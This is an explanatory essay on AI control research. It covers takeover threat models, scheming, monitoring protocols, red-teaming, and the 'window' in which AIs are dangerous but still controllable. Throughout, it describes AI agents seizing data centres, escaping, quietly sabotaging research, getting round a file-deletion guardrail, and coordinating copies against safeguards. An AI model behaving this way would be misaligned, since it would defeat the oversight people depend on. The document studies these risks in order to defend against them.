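# The period when AI is dangerous but still controllable, and whether control research can lengthen it

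## What is AI control, and why would anyone run an AI they do not trust?

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that develops and evaluates safeguards meant to prevent a catastrophe even if an AI system is deliberately trying to defeat them. Alignment, the older branch, seeks to build AI systems that do not want to cause harm. Control research began in 2023, and by 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all applied early versions of it to their own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks such as writing code or running experiments with little human help. The field's founders expect control to work only up to some level of AI capability, so much of the debate about its worth concerns how long developers will stay below that level and what anyone could do with the time.

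### Takeover, misalignment and scheming

Control researchers worry mainly about a takeover, in which AI systems gain power over humanity that humanity cannot win back. In their scenarios, the takeover starts inside an AI company. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the research organisation Redwood Research, described one such scenario in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. The company has perhaps 1,000 research staff and 100,000 copies of its newest AI, which each work about 15 times as fast as a person and together do almost all the research. These AIs might seize the company's data centre, copy themselves to machines elsewhere, or secretly sabotage the research on their successors. Shlegeris worries more about AIs seizing the data centre than about them escaping, because the data centre is where the computing power is. An escaped AI would start with no money and could run only a few copies of itself.

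For any of this to happen, the AI's goals must differ from the ones its developers intended. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) applies a narrower test: the AI must knowingly cause harm that its developer did not intend. This separates misalignment from misuse, where a person directs the AI to do harm, and from mistakes. The paper defines "knowingly" so broadly that even a learned "instinctive" bias qualifies. Talk of an AI "wanting" or "trying" is similar shorthand for what its behaviour steers towards, and implies nothing about an inner life.

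Some misaligned behaviour is easy to see. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes incidents in 2026 in which AI agents tried to hack government websites and outside companies, though people could still contain them. Scheming is harder to deal with. A scheming AI behaves well in training and tests in order to gain power later. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) uses a slightly wider definition, credited to Joe Carlsmith, in which the AI can have any hidden goal but pursues it only when it believes that nobody is training or testing it. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) uses the word much more loosely, applying it to coding agents that got round a guardrail against deleting files. The case for control rests on scheming in the strict sense, because a strict schemer would pass the same tests as a loyal AI, so good test results would not be evidence of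 good intentions.

It is doubtful that any AI in use today schemes in this sense. OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents and found several kinds of misbehaviour but no scheming, according to *ControlConf 2026* (2026), an account of the field's annual conference. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind analysed a million coding tasks and found that most of the flagged events came from agents misreading a request or being too eager to fulfil it. These findings offer little reassurance about later models, because a capable schemer would try to produce the same results.

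### Two lines of defence

The distinction on which the field rests comes from Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*. Alignment, in that essay, means making sure that the AI is not scheming. Control means making sure that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it were. A schemer then succeeds only where both have failed, and the risk is a product:

*chance of catastrophe from scheming = chance that the AI schemes × chance that a scheming AI defeats the safeguards*

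Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 10% chance of scheming and that the safeguards would stop nine schemers in ten. The chance that the AI schemes and is not stopped is then 1%. Halving either the chance of scheming or the safeguards' failure rate would halve that risk, so a developer who does not know how to make scheming less likely can still work on improving the safeguards.

The second factor is also easier to study. Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague at Redwood, explained why in an interview with Filan (2024), episode *27* of the podcast AXRP. He said nobody knows how an AI represents its intentions internally, or even whether training it on better feedback makes it more or less likely to work against its developers. But a developer can test whether an AI is able to get past a given set of safeguards without guessing its motives. A red team, a group that plays the attacker,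 can look for the best strategy open to the AI and see how far it gets.

Most of the safeguards are familiar. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists those one can reasonably assume a leading developer has: automated monitoring of what the agents do, restricted access to sensitive systems, and human review of a minority of cases. Human review is the most limited of these. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite, automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them.

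An older proposal that AI safety researchers called "boxing" also relied on containment. Greenblatt told Filan that control could be called "boxing" but that the name would mislead. People discussing boxing usually pictured an enormously powerful AI with almost no freedom to act. Control researchers more often picture AIs of roughly human ability with fairly broad permissions, because an AI without permissions does little useful work.

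### The comparison with disloyal employees

A company with tens of thousands of employees cannot make sure that none of them is working for somebody else. It can limit what a disloyal few can do by restricting who may open which files, keeping logs, and requiring a second person to approve sensitive changes. Redwood Research proposed that AI companies treat their models the same way, and Google DeepMind has since adopted the comparison. Shah and Flynn liken an untrusted agent to a rogue employee who already has access to the office. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on safety and alignment, told Kahn (2026, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents*) that the company wants a way to limit the damage if alignment, its main protection, fails.

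The comparison with human employees fails in some important ways. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that he guesses fewer than 1% of Google's employees are spies, so a colleague who checks a suspicious change is very probably honest. But if one copy of an AI model is scheming, the others most likely are too, so asking a second copy to check the first may add no protection. AI agents also work faster than any employee and on a larger scale. Four Flynn, Google DeepMind's head of security and privacy, told Kahn that one agent may do tasks from several different jobs, which makes it hard to assign permissions by role.

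In other respects, an AI developer has an advantage over an employer guarding against human spies. Spies go home in the evening and can talk to their handlers in private, whereas a developer controls nearly all the information that goes into and out of an AI. A company can test an employee's loyalty with a staged temptation once or twice, but it can test an AI thousands of times, and what it learns about one copy applies to the rest. Whether these advantages outweigh the disadvantages depends on how capable the AI is.

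### Why not simply leave it switched off?

A developer who suspects an AI of scheming could decline to run it, but present methods cannot fully remove that suspicion. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that he would be surprised if developers could get the probability of scheming below 5% by the time AIs become dangerous, and he doubted that a company would shelve its best model over a risk of that size. Later evidence mostly supports his first point. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. They also quote OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". Training the bad behaviour away once it appears does not help much either, and Greenblatt worries that it may only make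 the AI better at hiding.

Competition also gives companies a reason to run AIs they do not trust. A company that holds its AI back while its rivals continue falls behind, and may not make the world any safer if the rivals are more careless. As AIs do more of the work, each remaining human step causes more delay. Anthropic found that sessions with Claude, its AI model, spend around 80% of the time waiting for a person, according to Pistillo and colleagues. By August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 working days of AI effort for every day of human work. So developers are already running AIs whose loyalty they cannot establish.

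A careful developer might also run an AI it does not trust in order to use it for safety work. Redwood Research calls an AI "transformatively useful" if it could substantially reduce the risk from later AIs, most likely by speeding up research and some other tasks by a large factor, perhaps thirtyfold. Alignment research would be an obvious use, but a developer who wants this help before knowing how to align an AI has to get it from one that may be scheming. This is the most respectable reason for running a distrusted AI, though a company can also easily give it when its real motive is commercial.

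### Catching the AI in the act

Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* defines control as successful if a scheming AI is unable to cause a catastrophe before its developer catches it. Catching the AI means seeing it do something that is strong, direct evidence of scheming, such as planting a flaw in the company's security software and then exploiting it. By this standard, control can succeed even if the AI attempts an attack, and catching the attempt is a win for the developer.

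Catching an AI scheming changes what everybody knows. Beforehand, even the company's own staff may disagree about whether it is scheming. Afterwards, the developer can stop using the model and warn others who may unknowingly be running similar AIs, and governments have concrete evidence on which to base a law or an agreement. Researchers can examine what the AI was after and which safeguards held. Even a developer that keeps using the model is better placed to detect the next attempt. An attack is therefore risky for the AI too. Redwood argues that a scheming AI may get only one chance to attempt a takeover, just as writers on AI risk have long warned that people may get only one chance to stop it.

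Redwood Research gives two reasons why a company might run an AI that it plans to shut down if it catches the AI scheming. The company may think scheming is unlikely, with a probability of 10%, say, or people who disagree about the odds may accept the plan as a compromise.

The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that a company will shut down an AI after catching it scheming. In *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, a later Redwood Research essay, Shlegeris concedes that companies may well keep running an AI they know is scheming, sometimes because other people's AIs are even more dangerous and sometimes for no good reason. He guesses that continuing would add one to five times the risk already taken before the first catch. He thinks the company should at least disclose the discovery, stop nearly all use of that model and any equally capable one, and resume only if independent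 experts agree. Slow sabotage is a further problem, because an AI that does slightly worse research than it could, month after month, may never take a single action that gives it away.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers at Redwood began working on control in the middle of 2023. Shlegeris (2023), in *AI Control*, announced their first paper on 13 December, and ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, published it the following summer as Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2024), *AI Control*. In the paper, a developer wants to solve a series of programming problems without ever accepting code that is subtly wrong. It has a powerful AI that it does not trust and a weaker one that it does. The researchers devised safeguards, then tried to get round them, and found that some ways of combining the two models did much better than simple baselines.

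Redwood Research recalls that control could at first be thought of as a companion to alignment. In that picture, a company would release a dangerous AI only if it had both a good alignment argument and a good control argument. Shlegeris now puts less weight on this picture because he thinks companies are less likely than he once did to produce reliable safety arguments at all. Interest in control spread anyway. In 2025, Shah and colleagues made it the second of Google DeepMind's two lines of defence against misalignment, and about 200 people attended the field's conference in April 2026.

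Earlier safety researchers knew of such ideas but mostly dismissed them. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that this was because, while advanced AI seemed far off, people naturally thought about its eventual form, superintelligence, which means AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything. He and Greenblatt never disputed that control would fail against superintelligence. Redwood Research said from the start that the approach would not work for arbitrarily powerful AIs, and that developers would eventually need AIs that do not scheme.

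The inventors of AI control expect it to stop working eventually, so the case for it depends on what good it does in the meantime. One theory of change for control research, meaning an account of how the work would lead to the result its backers want, starts from the expectation that AIs will first become able to take over if nobody stops them, and only later become able to take over no matter what people do. Between those two points, they are dangerous but still controllable. Better safeguards would keep more capable AIs under control, and so could make this period longer. That would give people more time for the work that control cannot replace, above all learning how to build AIs that they have good reason to trust.

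## What exactly is the window, and what must be true for research to lengthen it?

The window is the range of capability in which AIs are dangerous but still controllable, and also the time that the most capable AIs spend in that range. Each end of the range is a takeover threshold, the lowest capability at which a misaligned AI could take over under a given set of safeguards. The threshold therefore moves when the safeguards change. The window runs from the threshold with no safeguards to the threshold with the safeguards in use. Writers on control assume different sets of safeguards, so their claims about the window are hard to compare without knowing which set each assumes.

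### Where the window opens and closes

In a January 2024 essay, Redwood Research defined the window by three properties an AI might have. An AI is transformatively useful if it can make later AIs much less risky, "very dangerous" if it could cause an existential catastrophe without countermeasures, and "uncontrollable" if it is so good at evading safeguards, or at sabotaging tests of them, that controlling it is infeasible.

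On this account, the window opens when an AI would be dangerous to a developer that had taken no precautions, and closes when no affordable precautions would be enough. The definition includes cost because Redwood grants that a developer might be able to control a very powerful AI only by making it too inefficient to be worth running. This is about the widest the window can be, since a developer that falls short of the best affordable safeguards will leave it earlier. Redwood also thought that developers could control the first transformatively useful AIs without a fundamental breakthrough, so a good part of the window depends more on developers making the effort than on new discoveries.

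The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a related range of AI capability, the "sweet spot", in which AIs are capable enough to improve safety work radically but cannot disempower humanity, given people's countermeasures. Its upper end is therefore the takeover threshold with the safeguards in use. Its lower end is the point at which AIs become that useful for safety work, and Carlsmith notes that the ability to disempower humanity might in principle arrive first. An AI that could take over an unguarded company but is not yet much help with safety research would be inside the window but outside the sweet spot. Above the sweet spot is what he calls the "spicy zone", where AIs could take over and people depend on their choosing not to.

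In a narrower usage, the "control window" is the period in which developers can control AIs that could have taken over if nobody had done any control research. It opens later than Redwood's range because it excludes AIs that a company's passwords, access rules and security team would have stopped anyway.

Some people instead describe the aim as raising "g(doom)", the level of general intelligence at which disaster comes. The name plays on "p(doom)", slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. They find g(doom) more useful because p(doom) depends on how everybody else behaves, so a researcher can hardly tell whether a given piece of work has lowered it. But someone who makes a company's servers 10% more secure might guess that an AI would now have to be 1% more intelligent to escape, and thousands of such contributions could add to whatever protection already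 exists. However, g(doom) is not specific to control, since better alignment methods also raise it if they mean that AIs become misaligned only at a higher level of capability.

| Formulation | Opens at the level where an AI could ... | Closes at the level where an AI could ... |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous but not yet uncontrollable | take over from a developer with no safeguards | defeat the best safeguards a developer could afford |
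| Sweet spot | radically improve safety work | take over despite the safeguards in use |
| Control window, narrow sense | take over despite the safeguards companies would have without control research | take over despite the safeguards in use |
| g(doom) | (a single level, with no opening) | cause disaster, given all present protection |
| Added window | take over despite present control methods | take over despite those methods and the results of further research |

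Only the last row measures what further research would achieve, which is what someone deciding whether to fund another year of control research needs to know. The full width of the window is a poor guide to this. If ordinary security and a few simple control methods account for most of the window, it could be wide even though further research would add very little to it. But present methods might barely control the first dangerous AIs, in which case nearly all of the useful range depends on work that nobody has done yet.

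### From capability to calendar time

The difference is easiest to see with numbers, though these are purely illustrative because nobody has a scale for measuring this. Suppose a misaligned AI needs 200 points of capability to take over from inside a company that has only the safeguards it would have had without control research. With basic control methods it needs 225, and with further research it would need 230. (The window actually opens somewhat below 200, because ordinary security already provides some protection, but the example leaves that stretch out.) The leading company's best AI has just reached 200 and gains 5 points a month.

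The company then has five months before its AI reaches 225. Further research would give it a sixth. In general:

*added time = (threshold with further research − threshold without it) ÷ points gained per month*

If the AI gained 10 points a month, the window would last two and a half months and the research would add two weeks, even though the safeguards would be just as good and the range of capability just as wide. Safeguards determine the width in points, and the speed of AI development determines how long a given width lasts. So there are two ways to gain time: control research, which moves the threshold, and capability restraint, which means slowing or halting the development of more capable AI for the sake of safety. Halving the original speed would add five months, five times as much as the research. It would also increase the time gained from further research, whose 5 points would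 add two months instead of one.

Progress would probably speed up rather than stay at 5 points a month, because AIs inside the window are, almost by definition, good enough to do a great deal of research, and developers can use them to build their successors. Carlsmith calls this the AI capabilities feedback loop. He sees it as racing against a safety feedback loop, in which AIs that people can safely use help to make the next ones safe. If the leading AI were gaining 10 points a month by the time it reached 225, the last 5 points would take only two weeks. Points at the top of the range may therefore add less time than points at the bottom.

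If a developer had no rivals and was willing to halt at 225 points, it could stay there for as long as it liked, so further control research would not give it more time. The research would give it extra capability by letting it work with a 230-point AI instead of a 225-point one. That might still be worth having if the more capable AI does better safety research.

Carlsmith suggests that if people can slow AI development only for a limited time, the sweet spot is a natural place to do it, because the AIs at that stage can make the most of the delay. He does not think this argument is decisive, because an earlier slowdown might make a later one easier by giving governments and companies practice and putting the necessary mechanisms in place. He also thinks people have good reason to distrust anyone who races towards danger while promising to slow down at the last second.

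The result changes if the leader has a rival that is 15 points behind, moves at the same speed and uses no control methods. The rival has 185 points when the leader has 200, so three months later it has an AI that could take control from it. The leader's basic methods would have lasted until month five and its improved ones until month six. Both dates come after the rival loses the ability to control its AI, so the leader's extra research adds no time to the window. The rival would have to be more than 25 points behind for the research to add any time, and at least 30 points behind for it to add the full month.

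But if the rival adopts the leader's basic methods, its threshold rises to 225, which it will not reach until month eight, so the leader again reaches its threshold first. The world's window grows from three months to five without any new research, and further research by the leader again adds a month. In this example, getting a careless company to use existing methods lengthens the window by twice as much as improving a careful company's methods.

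This arithmetic makes the leader's position look slightly worse than it is. A rival's AI that *could* take over might turn out to be well disposed, or might wait. The leader may also be able to raise the rival's threshold from outside. Carlsmith lists ways AIs could help protect the wider world from a rogue AI, such as finding and fixing software vulnerabilities and watching for rogue activity, and Redwood Research hopes that controlled AIs could help governments enforce their rules on other developers. If that worked, a 200-point AI at a careless company might no longer be able to take over much beyond the company. But this protection has to be in place within three months, and the rest of the world may not have known it was needed.

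### What has to be true

For control research to add time that does any good, six things have to hold.

1. **Some sufficiently capable AIs are misaligned.** More exactly, some AIs in the range between the old threshold and the new one must be ready to attempt a takeover. If alignment goes well up to that level, further control is insurance on a house that does not burn down. It may still have been sensible to buy it, because developers cannot yet tell whether an AI is scheming.
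2. **AIs become dangerous before they become uncontrollable.** If an AI that could take over from an unguarded company could also defeat the best safeguards, there is no range for research to widen. Carlsmith describes a similar "no sweet spot" view, on which AIs able to improve safety radically would already be able to disempower humanity despite all countermeasures.
3. **Research moves the threshold.** The comparison is with what would have happened otherwise. Companies have security teams and commercial reasons to keep their agents in order, and in time AIs themselves may propose better safeguards. If these would have produced the same methods by the time they were needed, the research has not moved anything.
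4. **Developers adopt the results.** A method that nobody uses leaves the threshold where it was. Redwood guessed in 2024 that once AI had doubled a company's speed, keeping its AIs under control might take 10% of the company's resources, though it added that good estimates were hard to give before anyone had seriously tried.
5. **No uncontrolled rival gets there first.** The rival could be another company, a government, or anyone with a copy of a sufficiently capable model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public. A developer has little say over how people run a model after publishing it.
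6. **People use the time well.** Somebody has to do safety research, negotiate an agreement or otherwise make the AIs that come afterwards less dangerous, and to do enough of it before the time runs out.

The consequences depend on which premise fails. If no AI is misaligned, the world is fine without the research. If AI becomes uncontrollable as soon as it becomes dangerous, the research is useless, the world is in trouble, and people would have done better to work on alignment or on slowing down. Most of the other premises can hold in part. For example, three of five leading developers might adopt a method, or the method might keep an AI under control for two extra weeks instead of a month.

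These premises also interact. Developers are more likely to adopt a safeguard that isn't burdensome, so research that reduces the burden of control can help even if it does not raise the highest capability level at which control is possible. The premise about rivals depends on adoption by every developer near the frontier, and the leader's own conscientiousness does little to secure that. Redwood stressed that even a single company would need to make a serious effort. It expects scheming models to defeat many naive safeguards trivially, and thinks a company would have to make control a core priority, as firms with a great deal to lose do with security.

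### Why a later takeover date is not enough

One way to test the argument from added time is to imagine two histories that differ only in whether anyone did further control research, and to compare the dates at which a misaligned AI first becomes able to take over. If the dates are the same, the research added no time and the argument fails, whatever else the research produced.

Control could be useful even if the window turned out to be very short, because some of its benefits would come before the window opens. An AI well below the takeover threshold could still do damage by sabotaging alignment research, hiding what it can do in tests, or preparing the ground for a more capable successor. Safeguards that catch such an AI might leave people with better-aligned AIs later, even if the same safeguards would fail against an AI at the threshold.

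Nor is a gap sufficient. In the illustrative case, research moves the date from month five to month six. If nobody does anything useful in between, the takeover that was possible in month five is possible in month six, and people have gained a month of ordinary life. That is worth something, but it is not what the argument promises. The safety work gained is roughly

$$W = \int_{t_1}^{t_2} r(t)\,dt$$

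where $t_1$ is the date at which an AI could take over without further research, $t_2$ is the later date that the research makes possible, and $r(t)$ is the rate at which people and AIs are doing useful safety work. A gap with $r$ close to zero is worth almost nothing. Because more capable AIs should be able to work faster, $r$ may be higher late in the window than early on, and a month gained at the end may be worth several at the beginning. This pulls against the earlier point that the last few points of capability may go by quickly: there may be less time there, and more to do with it.

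Redwood Research worked through an example of how long the necessary work might take. Suppose a company's researchers would need 30 years without AI help to make all earlier work obsolete, AIs speed up research thirtyfold, and control and other safety measures take three months to set up. The company then needs a year and three months. With AIs that speed up research 3,000 times, the research would take only a few days, but the setup would still take three months. Redwood argued that a developer therefore gains less than it might think by moving on to much more powerful AIs, which may also be much more dangerous.

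On the same figures, a five-month window leaves two months for research after three months of preparation. At thirty times the normal speed, those two months amount to five years of research. A sixth month would bring the total to seven and a half years, an increase of half, because the preparation would already be done. But that is only a quarter of the 30 years the company needs, and it is doubtful that a quarter of the research would bring a quarter of the safety. Half-finished alignment methods might help a great deal, or they might give a developer just enough confidence to go ahead with something it should have left alone. If the company had its safeguards ready when the window opened, it would gain three months of research without moving the threshold.

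The research that AIs do during the window also has to be good. A scheming AI that cannot attack anything may still do poor research, and an honest one may do poor research without anyone noticing. Time in the window helps only with dangers that work done in that time can reduce. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that scheming by the first transformatively useful AIs accounts for a relatively small part of the total risk. If he is right, even a well-used window could change the outcome little.

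### What one scale and one threshold leave out

Two AIs that both score 225 points on a single scale of capability can certainly differ in how hard they are to control. Redwood Research points out that an AI can be vastly superhuman at the board game Go without causing its developer any trouble. A fairly small set of abilities matters for control, chiefly hacking, persuasion and the manipulation of scientific results or arguments. An AI that was mediocre overall but extraordinary at hacking might be uncontrollable well before it was transformatively useful. Redwood thinks this is unlikely, partly because these abilities tend to rise along with general capability unless developers train for them specifically, but it calls the concern serious. An AI is also harder to control if it can reason at length in a form that people cannot read, because its developer loses one of the better ways of noticing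 a harmful plan.

An AI's usefulness also depends on the task. Carlsmith notes that different kinds of safety work may have different sweet spots, and that AIs might be able to help people coordinate before they can do alignment research.

In comments on Carlsmith's essay, Wentworth accepted one-dimensional capability as a reasonable simplification for a toy model, but objected that it was unclear whose safety line Carlsmith meant. Each developer has its own, and survival depends on all of them. Even for one company, the most capable AI it could safely run if it did everything right is very different from the most capable one it could safely run with its real habits and internal confusion. Wentworth doubted that any company of more than about ten people had ever done everything right in a new field. Carlsmith replied that he knew of these complications, had tried versions that included more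 of them, and had settled on the simple one. That is a fair defence of a sketch, but Wentworth's objection still applies to anyone who infers a threshold from a research result, because the result shows what a method can do when its inventors run it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, run into the same difficulty from another side. They define a "capability–control gap" as

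$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

that is, the consequential capabilities of AI at a given time minus society's capacity to understand, constrain and interrupt what AI does. They then concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure and that the subtraction is only shorthand. A growing gap need not mean that control has failed, since the safeguards may have had room to spare, and a constant gap may have been unsafe all along. They add that fairly limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions. On a scale that rates each AI by itself, a hundred thousand copies would score the same as one.

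The sharp threshold is also a simplification. An AI's chance of a successful takeover rises gradually with capability, rather than jumping from zero at 224 points to certainty at 225. The threshold is the level at which that chance becomes more than people are willing to accept, so two developers with identical AIs and safeguards could set it at different levels if they accept different risks. Further control research would lower the chance of success across a range of capability levels, including those everyone already considered safe enough. The degree of danger also varies above the threshold. Carlsmith observes that people are more exposed when AIs have many easy routes to power than when they have a few difficult ones, and more exposed when a handful of AIs could take power than when a great many would have to coordinate.

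Developers will not know exactly where they are on such a curve. Redwood estimated that if its tests put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming AI below 1%, the real figure would probably be between 5% and 20%, because the tests can fail. A company might therefore believe it was well inside the window when it was near its end. A careful company could use better tests to decide when to stop. In practice, that might save more time than a slightly stronger safeguard, even though better tests would not by themselves make an AI easier to control.

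The model in *Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, has no threshold. It divides the AI labour used to build future AI into cooperative and uncooperative parts, each of which tends to reproduce itself in the next generation of AIs. Some cooperative work also produces uncooperative AIs by accident, and people and cooperative AIs try to detect and correct the misbehaviour. Under EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, above the danger line of 10%, which the group set somewhat arbitrarily. In the runs that go wrong, control is lost without any single decisive event. The uncooperative share in these runs typically passes 20% about 1.4 years after AI labour has doubled the speed of AI development, and in the fastest runs it does so after about five months.

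These numbers deserve little weight. EleutherAI assumed that all misbehaviour is the kind that passes itself on to later AIs. It says this is not true today, and if only a fraction is of that kind, the uncooperative share stays small. The model also tracks how cooperative AIs are, not whether they could take over. The mechanism is more interesting than the figures. In the points example, the safeguards stay at 225 while the AI's capability rises towards that level. But if AIs increasingly build and run the safeguards, and some of them do the job badly on purpose, the safeguards can weaken as the AI becomes more capable. A company that watched only its AI's capability would then misjudge how much of the window was left. Watching for misbehaviour would help somewhat, since in the model the observed rate usually rises with the true rate. But EleutherAI found that every run that ended well had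 a counterpart that looked almost the same and ended badly.

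## Do AIs become dangerous before they become uncontrollable?

This period exists only if AIs become dangerous before they become uncontrollable. Redwood Research argued in January 2024 that they probably will, and that they will also become very useful before they become uncontrollable. The argument depends on which skills an AI needs for different tasks. Because it dates from when GPT-4 was among the strongest models in use, the models of late 2026 are a fair test of parts of it.

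### From usefulness to danger

Redwood begins with the jobs that a developer worried about later AIs would want done, taken from a list by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI strategy. The list includes alignment research, patching software, tracking rogue AIs, enforcing agreements and advising people on where the next danger is likely to come from.

An AI that greatly sped up this work would need broad knowledge, an understanding of its own situation, and the ability to make complicated plans, write software, reason about research and communicate well. An AI would need much the same abilities to survive on its own, gather power and influence, and use them for its own ends. Redwood judges the two kinds of task similarly difficult, and concludes that the first transformatively useful AIs will probably be very dangerous to anyone who takes no countermeasures.

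The inference from usefulness to danger is plausible but not conclusive. Research and takeover can draw on the same skills but need them at different levels, and a takeover also requires skills that research does not, such as keeping a secret for months from people who are looking for it. An AI could therefore be an excellent scientist but bad at conspiring. If Redwood is wrong in this way, that would be good news, since developers would get the help without the danger. But the argument also doesn't rule out the more troubling case, in which an AI becomes dangerous well before it becomes useful.

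### Why danger need not mean loss of control

Redwood thinks control fails mainly when an AI is "qualitatively wildly superhuman" in hacking, persuasion or manipulating research. An AI is wildly superhuman at something if a team of human experts, with good tools and perhaps months to work, could not work out how the AI's action produces its effect, or could not have come up with the action themselves. An AI that writes in an hour what a good engineer writes in a week does not qualify.

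An AI might have abilities that people do not understand or even notice. If a developer asked it for a new protein and received one that worked for reasons nobody could explain, people would at least know that they did not understand it. It would be worse if the AI wrote code that looked harmless but triggered a flaw nobody knew existed. The AI might also develop a plan without any visible sign of working on it, and people might never have thought of that plan even if they could follow it once they saw it. In a dangerous field, such abilities would defeat the safeguards and probably also the tests of those safeguards, because a red team struggles to measure an ability it cannot draw out or imagine.

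Early useful AIs probably will not be wildly superhuman at nearly everything, because they do not need to be. A developer can run a huge number of copies at high speed, so an AI about as good as a top human scientist should be transformatively useful. An AI that is wildly superhuman at nearly everything very likely had a weaker predecessor that was already this useful. This assumes that capability grows in fairly small steps. A developer whose next model is far better than its last could skip the predecessor.

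An otherwise ordinary AI could still have a single extraordinary skill, perhaps because its developer trained for it on purpose. Redwood concedes that control would not work on a possibly scheming AI that designs proteins by methods people can't understand, unless the developer made it do the work in a way they could follow. The developer could instead put the skill in a separate tool, which the AI would use as a human scientist does, or give the skill only to copies of the AI that have no opportunity to misuse it. None of the jobs on Karnofsky's list seems to require wildly superhuman skill in a dangerous field.

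The skill might also arrive by accident. Language models are far better than humans at predicting the next piece of a text. Nobody wanted that skill for its own sake, but training for it turned out to be the easiest way to make a decent chatbot. If the only large body of training text had consisted of people extorting and manipulating one another, a model might have become very good at extortion long before it was much use as an assistant. Real training data is more varied, and in 2024 language models had roughly the same relative strengths and weaknesses as humans. Redwood estimated a chance of perhaps 30–40% that early useful AIs would get a large part of their abilities by imitating human thinking, though it admitted that it had few cases to go on. Such AIs would naturally have a fairly human mix of strengths and weaknesses.

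Some critics worried more specifically about hacking, because a model trained on most of the world's public code might already have learned where that code's undiscovered flaws are. Redwood was not persuaded that a model with human-level programming ability would notice them automatically. As a fallback, it suggested that a company could write new software and keep most of its AIs from reading the code, though this would not protect against hardware flaws.

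### The position of a scheming AI

An AI without wildly superhuman skill in any dangerous field might still get past any safeguards the company can afford. Redwood doubts this, mostly because the AI would be in such a bad position at a company that took control seriously.

The AI would have little reliable information about whether a situation was real, how much time had passed, or what its developers had learned since. Most of its apparent opportunities to misbehave would be tests, and it would have to recognise the rare real one quickly. Its copies would also have to settle on the same plan with little chance to confer, and they might fail because they chose different plans that were equally good.

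A scheming AI could not practise its attack. Redwood draws a comparison with Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that has so far protected enormous sums from people with strong reasons to steal them. A thief who fails to break into Coinbase can try something else from another address, but a scheming AI that fails may not get another chance. The red team can fail any number of times while it looks for weaknesses. Waiting does not solve the AI's problem, because the safeguards may improve in the meantime, partly through the AI's own work.

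All this makes control look feasible but doesn't prove that it is. Redwood says this part of its case is the hardest to justify briefly. Every control technique it had considered would fail under some conditions, and it was optimistic because it had thought through many cases and found that an AI would have difficulty getting round all the techniques at once. That is an informed judgement, but someone who had thought through different cases might reach a different one.

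Whether a strong AI can be controlled also depends on having something trustworthy to check it. In 2024 Redwood was confident that GPT-4 was not scheming, so a company could use it to monitor more capable models. Redwood would have been much more pessimistic if every model smarter than GPT-3 had been secretly cooperating against people. It thought control could still work if an AI did the equivalent of about three months of human thinking that nobody could read, but not if it did a thousand years' worth. An AI can therefore become uncontrollable without being exceptionally good at any one thing, if it gets far enough ahead of the people and weaker AIs that check its work.

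### Smart enough to help, too weak to rebel?

Some sceptics deny that AIs can be useful and controllable at once. One version of their argument, from October 2025, concerns a scenario that Ryan Greenblatt had used as an illustration, in which AIs outclass the best human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other fields that need only a computer. The sceptics reply that AIs this capable might already be able to take over the world, given how fast they run and how many there are.

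They also expect these AIs to discover their own misalignment. Any set of instructions contains conflicts and ambiguities, and an AI that stopped to ask about each one would never get anything done, so it has to weigh its aims against each other by itself. An AI that does this well would probably also be good at examining its own aims and seeing where they differ from its developers'. Its job would also be to spend the equivalent of years thinking about what drives AIs. On this view, an AI that could solve alignment would also be intelligent enough to question its reasons for doing so.

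The sceptics do not think developers can rely on weaker AIs to solve alignment. There may be a range of ability in which an AI could solve alignment but could neither defeat humanity nor design a successor that would. If so, they expect the range to be narrow, and developers could not safely aim for it with their present tools. Companies racing one another would build more capable AIs anyway.

Part of this objection does not apply to control research, which already assumes that the AI may know it is misaligned. Greenblatt's reply also distinguishes getting useful work from controlled AIs from handing all safety research over to them, which the sceptics conflate. He does not think people could hand over all safety research to AIs too weak to rebel, because AIs to which people deferred so completely could, almost by definition, take over, and so would have to be aligned. But he expects controlled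 AIs to do a good deal of useful work short of full automation, some of which would go into making the later, expert-level AIs trustworthy.

He also sets a lower standard for aligning those later AIs than the sceptics do. The AIs would have to robustly pursue the intended aims while they do safety research and manage the situation, even on open-ended tasks that people find hard to check, but they would not need a complete grasp of human values. He thinks developers could well meet this standard with effort, and that its main requirement, that the AIs not scheme, might even be met by default. The sceptics answer that nobody knows how to put specific goals into any AI, weak or strong. They suspect that anyone who understood minds well enough to align a weak AI would already know most of what is needed to align a superintelligence.

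The two sides therefore agree that AIs able to do all the safety research could take over if they were misaligned. They disagree about whether partial progress on alignment helps much. Greenblatt thinks it makes the next AIs appreciably safer, in which case controlled AIs can contribute to that progress. The sceptics think it adds almost no safety until the problem is very nearly solved. If the remaining work requires a few insights of genius, even ten thousand competent assistants may not produce one. Better safeguards would not settle the disagreement, because it depends on what kind of problem alignment is.

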